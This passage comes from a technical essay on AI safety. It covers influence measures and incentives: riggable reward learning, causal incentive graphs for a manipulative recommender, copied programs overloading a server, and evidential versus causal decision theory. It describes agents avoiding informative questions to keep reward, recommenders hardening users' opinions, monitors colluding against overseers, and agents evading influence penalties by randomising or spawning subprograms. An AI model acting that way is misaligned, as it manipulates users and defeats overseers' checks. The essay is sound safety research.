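policy → history ← environment → reward function

In the second graph, the agent can still learn about the reward function from the history, because the environment is a common cause of both. Similarly, the umbrella agent could learn about the rain but not change it. A measure that conditioned on the history would therefore show a strong dependence in both graphs, and couldn't distinguish an agent that discovers its goal from one that chooses it.

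The ordering can differ from the order of events in time. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. The process is uninfluenceable if somebody wrote the function an hour ago, but if somebody will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. If the instruction refers to what would have been in the envelope in an hour's time had nobody switched the agent on, the process is again uninfluenceable. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

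In a general repair, the designer chooses a default policy and defines the right goal as whatever the agent would have learned by following it. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld, with money worth 10 to a banker on one side of the agent and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor on the other. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The father stood one square away and the mother two. The default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. They trained both agents 1,000 times for each setting.

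| What the parents would say | Behaviour of the standard agent | Its true reward | True reward with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, though it already knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate answers, equally likely | Asks the father, because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

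The second row is the most worrying. Until the agent asks a parent, it remains split between the two goals, so the money is worth half of 10 to it. It knows that either parent would say "doctor", and it avoids asking. The behavior in the first row is milder but also irrational, since going straight to the money would be better for both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process is close to this kind of failure, because its reward functions can be relabeled so that the best policy is certain to give up reward under all of them.

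They also prove that the two properties are partially equivalent. If the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. In the middle case of the parents example, the counterpart gives the child strange goals. If both parents would say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Since the average goals are the same, the best behaviour is also the same, including any swapping of rewards. A designer who proves that the goal is settled before the agent acts should therefore also check what the goal is.

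The repair has a serious practical drawback for an off switch. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A designer who wants to be able to correct the agent's goal later can't also settle every fact that determines it in advance. The default policy must also have results that people would accept, and the agent needs a model good enough to work out what those results would have been.

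### Incentives on influence diagrams

All of these methods are meant to stop an agent from *wanting* to affect a variable. A graph can often show whether an agent has such an incentive. An *influence diagram* is a graph with a decision node, which has no fixed rule until somebody chooses a policy, and one or more utility nodes, whose expected total the agent maximises. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) notes that the arrows in such diagrams don't always represent causes, so it requires that they do. This requirement is necessary because some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, as *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) reports.

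The instrumental control incentive, which Mr Jones lacked for rain, has an exact definition. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as the *control incentive* to improve on an older concept that counted any variable the agent would gain from setting, even one it could not change.

Let U be the agent's utility, W a variable, and d an alternative decision. Write U(W_d) for the utility if the agent acts as it normally would, but W takes the value it would have had under d. There is an instrumental control incentive on W if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation and some d for which

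E[U(W_d)] ≠ E[U]

The calculation gives W a value that the agent could have caused by deciding differently, but keeps the agent's actual decision fixed everywhere else. If this changes the expected utility, some of the agent's utility comes through W.

Carey adds the *impact incentive*, which also covers side effects. The designer chooses a baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold. An impact incentive on W exists if every optimal policy moves W from its baseline value by more than the threshold, whether or not moving it helps the agent.

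The tests on the graph follow from these definitions:

- An instrumental control incentive on W requires a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through W.
- An impact incentive on W requires a directed path from the decision to W and another from the decision to a utility node. The second doesn't have to pass through W.

Like the earlier path tests, these tests can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. They cover a single decision, though Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing a whole policy for an MDP can count as a single decision.

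### The recommender

Suppose a recommender system chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect clicks directly and also through the user's opinions:

posts → opinions → clicks, and posts → clicks

A directed path runs from the decision through opinions to clicks, so the system may have an instrumental control incentive to change users' opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the agent's utility, which removes the incentive. A *path-specific objective* is one that leaves out the effects of a decision along chosen paths. Taylor's rule for the off switch works on the same principle.

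But the arrow from posts to opinions is still there. These made-up figures are for 100 users and three series of posts:

| Series | Clicks if opinions stayed as they were | Actual clicks | Users whose opinions harden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced news | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Outrage | 45 | 55 | 30 |
| A slow-building conspiracy | 30 | 60 | 50 |

A system rewarded for actual clicks chooses the conspiracy, which few people would click on at first but more would click on once it had changed their minds. The redesigned system uses the first column and chooses outrage, because people would click on it even with their original opinions. It has no instrumental control incentive over opinions, but it hardens the opinions of 30 users whom balanced news would not have affected. Its causal influence on the chance that a user's opinion hardens is 0.30, with balanced news as the baseline. An auditor who checked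 only for an instrumental control incentive would miss all of this influence. Checking for an impact incentive would reveal it, because the best policy for the redesigned system always moves opinions away from the baseline.

An impact penalty would change the choice. If the system loses one click for each user whose opinions harden, the three series score 40, 25 and 10 on actual clicks, so balanced news wins. Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is deliberate manipulation, because it leaves people free to change their minds for other reasons. An impact penalty suits cases where the designer knows how the variable ought to behave and wants the system to keep it that way. The penalty adds an arrow from opinions to the agent's utility, so it creates the kind of instrumental control incentive that the path-specific objective removes. Carey sees this as useful if politically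 motivated creators are driving users to extremes and the recommender should defend against it. But if the baseline is the user's starting opinions, the system also has a reason to stop people from changing their minds on their own, like the agent that took the sushi off the conveyor belt.

#### Estimating the redesigned objective

The first column of the table is harder to obtain than the second because nobody can observe how a user whose opinions have changed would have behaved if those opinions had stayed the same. Carey notes that no experiment can measure this without further assumptions. Carey and colleagues suggest training the click predictor on users who have each seen only one post, or assuming that one post doesn't affect the response to the next. The first option discards most of the data, and the second assumes that the opinion change the designer is worried about doesn't happen.

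Impact penalties need less information if they compare the distribution of opinions under two policies instead of each person's opinion. A randomised trial can measure both distributions. However, this comparison can miss large changes in individual opinions. If a population were split evenly between left-wing and right-wing users and a recommender switched every user to the other side, the distribution would stay the same.

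Correlated variables cause another problem. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the conspiracy also makes people angry, and 20 of its 30 extra clicks come from anger. If the designer holds opinions fixed in the objective but overlooks anger, the conspiracy scores 30 + 20 = 50, which beats 45 for outrage if none of outrage's extra clicks come from anger. The system then hardens opinions as much as it did before the redesign, even though its objective doesn't reward this, because the posts that produce anger also harden opinions. It is therefore useful to know that the two variables are evidentially dependent, since optimising one may also move the other.

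The tests also depend on what the designer counts as the agent. Carey describes a system that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system, the next state lies on a path from its decision to its reward, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, and its effect on the next state is a side effect. The program and its effect on the next state are the same in both cases.

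## Predictors and copies: when non-causal dependence may deserve to count

The designer's choice of what to count as the agent matters even more when one program runs in many places at once, or when other people can predict what it will do. Humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that AI systems may meet both often, because other agents can duplicate or inspect their code.

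### A thousand copies of one program

Suppose 1,000 copies of one program run on different customers' computers. Each copy can send a request that adds 0.1 units of load to a shared server, which fails at 50 units. All the copies receive the same signal about whether the day is busy or quiet, and the program sends its request only on busy days. On a busy day the load is therefore 100 units, and the server fails.

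A causal measure assigns almost no influence to one copy's act. Blocking one request on a busy day lowers the load from 100 units to 99.9, and the server fails anyway. Each copy gets a score of zero for a failure that the copies alone brought about, much as each of the two AIs aiming the laser had almost no measured impact. Adding up the thousand copies' scores recovers the 100 units of load but still gives zero for the failure.

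The error is worst when the copies all act the same way. If each copy instead flipped its own fair coin, the other 999 would send exactly 499 requests about 2.5% of the time. One more request would then bring the server down, so each copy's causal influence on the failure would be about 0.025. When the copies all send or all hold back, no single request changes whether the server fails, so each copy's causal influence is zero.

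Intervening on the program gives a much better answer. If somebody replaces it with a version that never sends requests, the load on a busy day falls from 100 units to zero and the server stays up. Conditioning on one copy's act also gives 100 units, since anyone who sees one request can infer the other 999. This example is the strongest argument for counting some evidential dependence, which here reveals a real danger that the causal measure of a single act misses.

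But conditioning also picks up anything else that varies with the shared signal. Suppose human customers add 30 units on busy days and 10 on quiet days. The load is then 130 units when a given copy sends a request and 10 when it doesn't. Of that 120-unit difference, 20 units come from the change in human demand, which the program doesn't affect. Replacing the program changes a busy day's load from 130 units to 30, so the program's influence is still 100.

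The table adds two variations without human customers. In one, each copy draws its own random number every day and sends a request with probability 0.6. In the other, 1,000 firms each wrote their own program, and all the programs respond to the signal in the same way.

| Difference in load, in units | Conditioning on one act | Intervening on one act | Intervening on one program |
|---|---|---|---|
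| Identical copies | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Identical copies and human customers | 120 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Copies that randomise separately | 0.1 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 1,000 separately written programs | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The copies that randomise separately cause a serious problem for conditioning. They add about 60 units, so the server fails almost every day, but one copy's act carries no information about the others. Copies trained to lower an evidential penalty could therefore learn to randomise and keep overloading the server. With the separately written programs, the mistake is the opposite one, because conditioning wrongly attributes the whole 100 units to each firm.

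### Intervening on the policy

A *mechanised causal graph* includes the policy as a variable in its own right. Every ordinary variable in the graph has an extra parent, called its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of an agent's act is its policy. For Newcomb's problem, the important arrows are:

- policy → act → payoff
- policy → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

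With a 95% accurate predictor, conditioning on the act gave an influence of 0.90 over the opaque box because the act is evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction. Intervening on the act gave zero because it cuts the arrow from the policy to the act. Intervening on the policy changes both the act and the prediction, so the influence is again 0.90.

This last 0.90 is ordinary causal influence. The predictor examined the policy before filling the box, and a different policy would have led it to act differently. Traders who buy on Friday because they expect an agent to buy on Monday are also responding to the agent's policy. A policy-level measure therefore counts much of what looks like influence over the past while remaining causal.

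Changing the policy differs from conditioning when the correlation doesn't run through the policy. Suppose the predictor looked only at which company built the agent, and the company's agents happen to choose alike. Conditioning could still give 0.90, but changing this agent's policy wouldn't change what is in the box. The same goes for the trading AI that pays $100 million because payment is evidence against a scandal. If its policy were to refuse instead, that would affect when the researcher asks for money, but not whether there is a scandal.

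Even a poor predictor can matter to an agent's choice. In their work on sequential decision theories, Everitt and colleagues calculate that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box once the predictor is right slightly more than 50.05% of the time. They suggest that employers judging whether their staff are trustworthy may easily do better than that. But at 50.05%, the policy's influence on the box is only 0.001, so an agent can have a strong evidential reason to choose an act and almost no influence of any kind.

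A designer must also decide whether to condition on what the agent has seen. In one variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing the million. Once the agent sees the full box, its choice provides no further information about the contents, so a measure that conditions on the observation gives zero. MacDermott and colleagues call a calculation *updateless* if it evaluates the policy without conditioning on the agent's observations. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of taking both boxes earns $11,000 on average, and a policy of leaving the thousand when the million is there earns $990,010. Nearly all of the gap arises because the box is full 1% of the time under the first policy and 99% of the time under the second.

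An experimenter can estimate such effects by randomly assigning policies, rather than acts, to agents. For the shared server, each assignment has to cover a whole deployment. If only 100 of the 1,000 copies run the request-sending version, they add 10 units and the server stays up, so the experimenter gets no warning of what happens when all 1,000 run it.

### Copies with and without a common file

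In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with identical code must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. "Changing the agent's policy" can mean a physical intervention, which changes what one agent's code compiles into and leaves its twin unchanged. It can also mean a logical intervention, which changes what that code compiles into wherever it runs, and so changes both agents.

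*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes using logical dependence. The agent asks what would follow if its decision function gave a different output, so it cooperates with its twin, while causal decision theory recommends defecting. MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn the effects of logical interventions from observation and experiment.

An outside designer can often avoid this difficulty. All 1,000 copies come from one file, which the designer can edit before distributing it. The edit is a physical intervention on a common cause of the copies' policies, and its effects are measurable. The 1,000 firms' programs have no common file. If they behave alike because the same training data shaped them, the data can have an influence of 100 units even though each program has an influence of 0.1. Someone who believes in logical causation might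 say that programs computing the same function influence each other even without a common origin, but no experiment on one of them could confirm this.

This matters for proposals to have AI systems monitor one another. MacDermott and colleagues warn that such systems might collude against their overseers if they reason in ways that let them cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they will defect. Suppose two monitors run the same program and both overlook violations. Forcing one to report honestly would leave the other unchanged, so a measure that considers one monitor's act at a time would not capture their shared failure.

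### Can an agent control what it doesn't cause?

Some philosophers go further and argue that an agent controls its copy's act without causing it. If a deterministic agent and its copy receive identical inputs in separate rooms, they cannot act differently, so the agent shouldn't base its choice on what would happen if they did. Either both cooperate or both defect, and the agent's own decision settles which. If the agent wants its copy to press a particular button, it can always bring this about by pressing the same button itself.

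The obvious objection to saying that the agent controls its copy's act is that the act already follows from facts about the past. In a deterministic world, so does everything the agent will cause tomorrow. If that doesn't prevent the agent from controlling tomorrow's events, the argument goes, it doesn't prevent the agent from controlling the copy's act either.

This view can distinguish the copies from the umbrella example by considering what happens when the agent acts on a whim. Its copy has the same whim, so their actions still match, whereas carrying an umbrella at random is no longer a sign of rain. The case for control weakens if the copies have slightly different inputs, and a designer would then have to check how much of the correlation remains.

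Soares and Fallenstein complain that causal reasoning picks low-scoring acts on a broad class of problems where high scores are possible. Bets about the past are perhaps the sharpest example. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. Let P be the proposition that they rule out its raising its arm. It must accept one of these bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
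|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

P is true exactly when the arm stays down, so raising it always loses $1 and keeping it down always wins $1. Causal decision theory treats the probability p of P as fixed, because the agent can't change the past. It values raising the arm at 11p − 1 and keeping it down at 11p − 10, so it recommends raising it, which is certain to lose $1. *Causal Decision Theory is false* rejects the theory because of a bet with these payoffs. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, credits the example to the philosopher Arif Ahmed and agrees that the agent should keep its arm down. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends causal decision theory against a related dilemma about determinism, partly by treating the laws of nature as predictors.

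The causal reply is that a copy's act is evidence about the world but gives the agent no power over it. If a technician seizes one copy's controls, the other copy carries on as before. Kment describes a related argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If you knew what the opaque box contained, you would take both boxes whatever it was, so you should do what your better-informed self would do. An auditor could reason similarly about the server. After counting the requests from 999 copies, the auditor would attribute only 0.1 units to the last copy, whatever the count was.

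Treating control without causation as influence also counts the same load many times. If each of the 1,000 copies controls all of them, their influence adds up to 100,000 units on a day when the load is 100. Crediting the file with 100 units counts the load once. In a deterministic world, an agent would also be credited with influence over every past fact that its act reveals. It seems possible to accept the argument as advice about how to choose and still reject it as a measure of influence.

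### When the act adds no evidence

Evidential theorists have a standard answer to the charge that they mistake signs for causes. A variable G *screens off* an act S from an outcome C if, once we know G, learning the act tells us nothing more about C:

P(C | G, S) = P(C | G, not S)

Everitt and colleagues give an example in which half of all people have a parasite that attracts them to cats. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting has a utility of 1 and infection a utility of −10. Conditioning on the act gives an expected utility of −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, so an evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten. Intervening on the act gives −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so a causal agent does.

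Now suppose the parasite works by producing an urge to pet, and the agent notices the urge. The agent's probability of infection rises to, say, 0.8, but the act then gives no further evidence of infection. Petting now scores −7 and not petting −8, so the evidential agent also pets the kitten. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, because the agent can feel the "tickle" that prompts the act. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that in causal terms the defence amounts to conditioning on common causes.

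It fails if the agent can't detect its own motive. A parasite could change what its host wants without producing any noticeable urge. An auditor has the same problem if the log doesn't record why the agent acted, and with a large neural network it may be unclear what to record.

In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both depend on the agent's policy, so noticing a mood or an urge doesn't remove the correlation between them unless it reveals the decision. Vassend mentions Richard Jeffrey's proposal that the agent condition on having decided. This screens off the act from the prediction, but evidential theory then recommends taking both boxes, which many of its defenders consider wrong.

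For the 1,000 copies, screening off removes too much. Conditioning on the kind of day would remove the 20 units that come from human customers, but it would also remove the program's own 100 units, because the program always does the same thing on the same kind of day, leaving no variation to compare. To keep the 100 units and remove the 20, a designer has to hold the day fixed and change the program.

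### Treating a whole plan as evidence

Once an agent acts more than once, evidential reasoning can take two forms. *Action-evidential* reasoning treats only the next act as evidence, while *policy-evidential* reasoning treats everything the agent plans to do as evidence. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference by adding a doctor to the parasite example. The doctor charges 4 and always cures the infection. Of 1,000 agents who don't see the doctor:

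| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Meet no kitten | 400 | 0 |
| Meet a kitten and pet it | 80 | 100 |
| Meet a kitten and don't pet it | 20 | 400 |

Both kinds of evidential agent would leave a kitten alone, so they compare seeing the doctor with staying at home and not petting. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat staying at home as evidence about the infection, so it expects a 40% chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten and a 60% chance of meeting one. If it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, its chance of infection is 20/420. Staying at home is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10 × 20/420), or about −4.3. This is worse than the −4 for seeing the doctor, so the agent sees the doctor.

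The policy-evidential agent counts only agents whose acts fit the whole plan. These are the 420 who met a kitten and didn't pet it and half of the 400 who met no kitten. In the model, those 400 still choose a second act, which has no effect, and are equally likely to choose either option. Of the 620 agents counted, 220 are infected, so the plan seems to be worth −10 × 220/620, or about −3.5, and the agent stays at home.

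Half the agents are infected whatever they plan, so planning not to pet kittens doesn't lower the risk of infection, and the plan is really worth −5. The policy-evidential result also depends on the meaningless second act. If the model gave the planned choice a probability of 0.9 instead of ½, the plan would seem to be worth −4.9, and the agent would see the doctor. An influence measure built this way would show the plan lowering the risk of infection from 50% to about 35%. So moving from acts to policies doesn't prevent false credit if the designer still conditions on the policy.

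Causal reasoning has only one form in this setting. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone, because an intervention on a later act gives no information about earlier events. The causal agent plans to pet any kitten it meets, assigns staying at home a value of −4.4, and sees the doctor.

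This result is compatible with the one in Newcomb's problem, where changing the policy did more than changing the act, because the two calculations change different things. Everitt and colleagues define an intervention on a policy as a series of interventions on the acts, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, including anything a predictor has already done. In a mechanised graph, the policy is a separate variable that a predictor can read. A designer who reports the effect of "intervening on the policy" should specify which calculation produced it.

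### The influence of leaving things alone

Vassend's main objection to evidential theory uses an everyday case with no predictors or copies. Suppose your computer works well apart from an occasional freeze, you know nothing about repairing computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. It seems true that leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work, and that tinkering with it in any way will make it less likely to work. Together these claims imply that you should leave it alone, but Vassend argues that evidential theory can't accept both.

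The reason is easy to see if each act has a probability. Suppose that you leave the computer alone 80% of the time, that it then works with probability 0.9, and that it works with probability 0.5 after tinkering. Its overall probability of working is 0.82. Learning that you left it alone raises this to 0.9, so on the evidential reading leaving it alone does make a difference. The overall figure is an average, and it can't equal the figure for one act if every other act has a lower one. (Vassend doesn't assume that the acts have probabilities.)

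In the causal version, leaving the computer alone is not an intervention on it. Suppose the computer works only when two components are in the same state, which happens 90% of the time because one follows the other. Forcing the component that follows into either state breaks this link, and the computer then works half the time if the other component is equally likely to be in either state. Doing nothing leaves the probability at 90%, so both claims are true.

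An evidential theorist can point out that their theory still ranks the acts correctly, since 0.9 is better than 0.5. Vassend replies that a theory of rational choice should also explain why an act is best, and that people often have to decide without precise probabilities. He adds that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the difference between the two theories disappears.

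The objection is mainly about the baseline an influence measure uses. Mutual information compares each act with an average over acts, so inaction can contribute to the score. The same is true of causal action influence, even if the designer estimates it from randomised acts. A designer who wants inaction to score zero has to compare each act with the undisturbed system.

### Averaging the two theories

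Kment tries to combine the two views. He argues that an agent should evaluate an act by considering possible situations in which it performs the act and everything its decision can't affect is as it actually is. If those unaffected facts determine what the agent does, it should reason evidentially. If they don't, it should reason causally. When the agent is unsure, it should take an average, weighted by its probability w that the unaffected facts determine its act:

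value = w × (evidential value if they do) + (1 − w) × (causal value if they don't)

In the bet about the past, w is 1, so the agent keeps its arm down and wins $1. Kment's account agrees with causal theory on some versions of Newcomb's problem and disagrees on others. He has to restrict the rule that an agent should always prefer an option that pays more regardless of the facts its choice doesn't affect.

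Kment offers this as a theory of choice. If a designer used the same weights for an influence measure, with w at 0.9, one copy's influence on the server's load would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 90 units. But most software is deterministic given its inputs and any random numbers it uses, so w would be close to 1 for nearly every AI agent. That includes the umbrella agent, which would again score about 0.75 for influence over the rain. Determinism may be a good reason for an agent to reason evidentially, but it doesn't help an auditor tell whether a correlation is due to copying or coincidence.

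### What penalised agents would do

Suppose a designer penalises influence over whether the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is full, with taking both boxes as the baseline and μ set at $1 million. The agent chooses evidentially, so before the penalty it values taking one box at $950,000 and taking both at $51,000. If R is 0.90, the penalty for taking one box is $900,000, which reduces its value to $50,000, so the agent takes both.

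In the server example, suppose each request is worth 1 to the copy that sends it, μ is 2, and R is the change in the probability of failure on a busy day. If R is 1, sending scores −1, so no copy sends. If R is 0, sending scores 1, so every copy sends and the server fails. The last row of the table uses Kment's weights with w set to 0.9.

| How the designer computes R | R for taking one box | Boxes taken | R for sending a request | Server |
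|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 0.90 | Both | 1 | Stays up |
| Intervening on the act | 0 | One | 0 | Fails |
| Intervening on the policy | 0.90 | Both | 1 | Stays up |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | One | 0.9 | Stays up |

Conditioning and intervening on the policy give the same result here, but an agent can escape the evidential penalty more easily. Copies can escape it by randomising separately, and in Newcomb's problem the agent can escape it by looking inside the opaque box first. Everitt and colleagues show that an unpenalised evidential agent would refuse a free look, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents. An agent under an evidential penalty may have a reason to look, because its act is then no longer evidence about the contents and R falls to zero. An updateless policy measure doesn't change when the agent looks.

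The policy measure has practical difficulties of its own. The 1,000 requests are worth 1,000 in total, so if the designer penalizes the program once for the failure, μ must exceed 1,000 to keep the server up. Setting μ at 2 works only if every copy receives the full penalty. A program could also write 1,000 different programs to send the requests, and each of those programs would have an influence of only 0.1 units. To measure the full effect, the designer would have to intervene on the program that wrote them.
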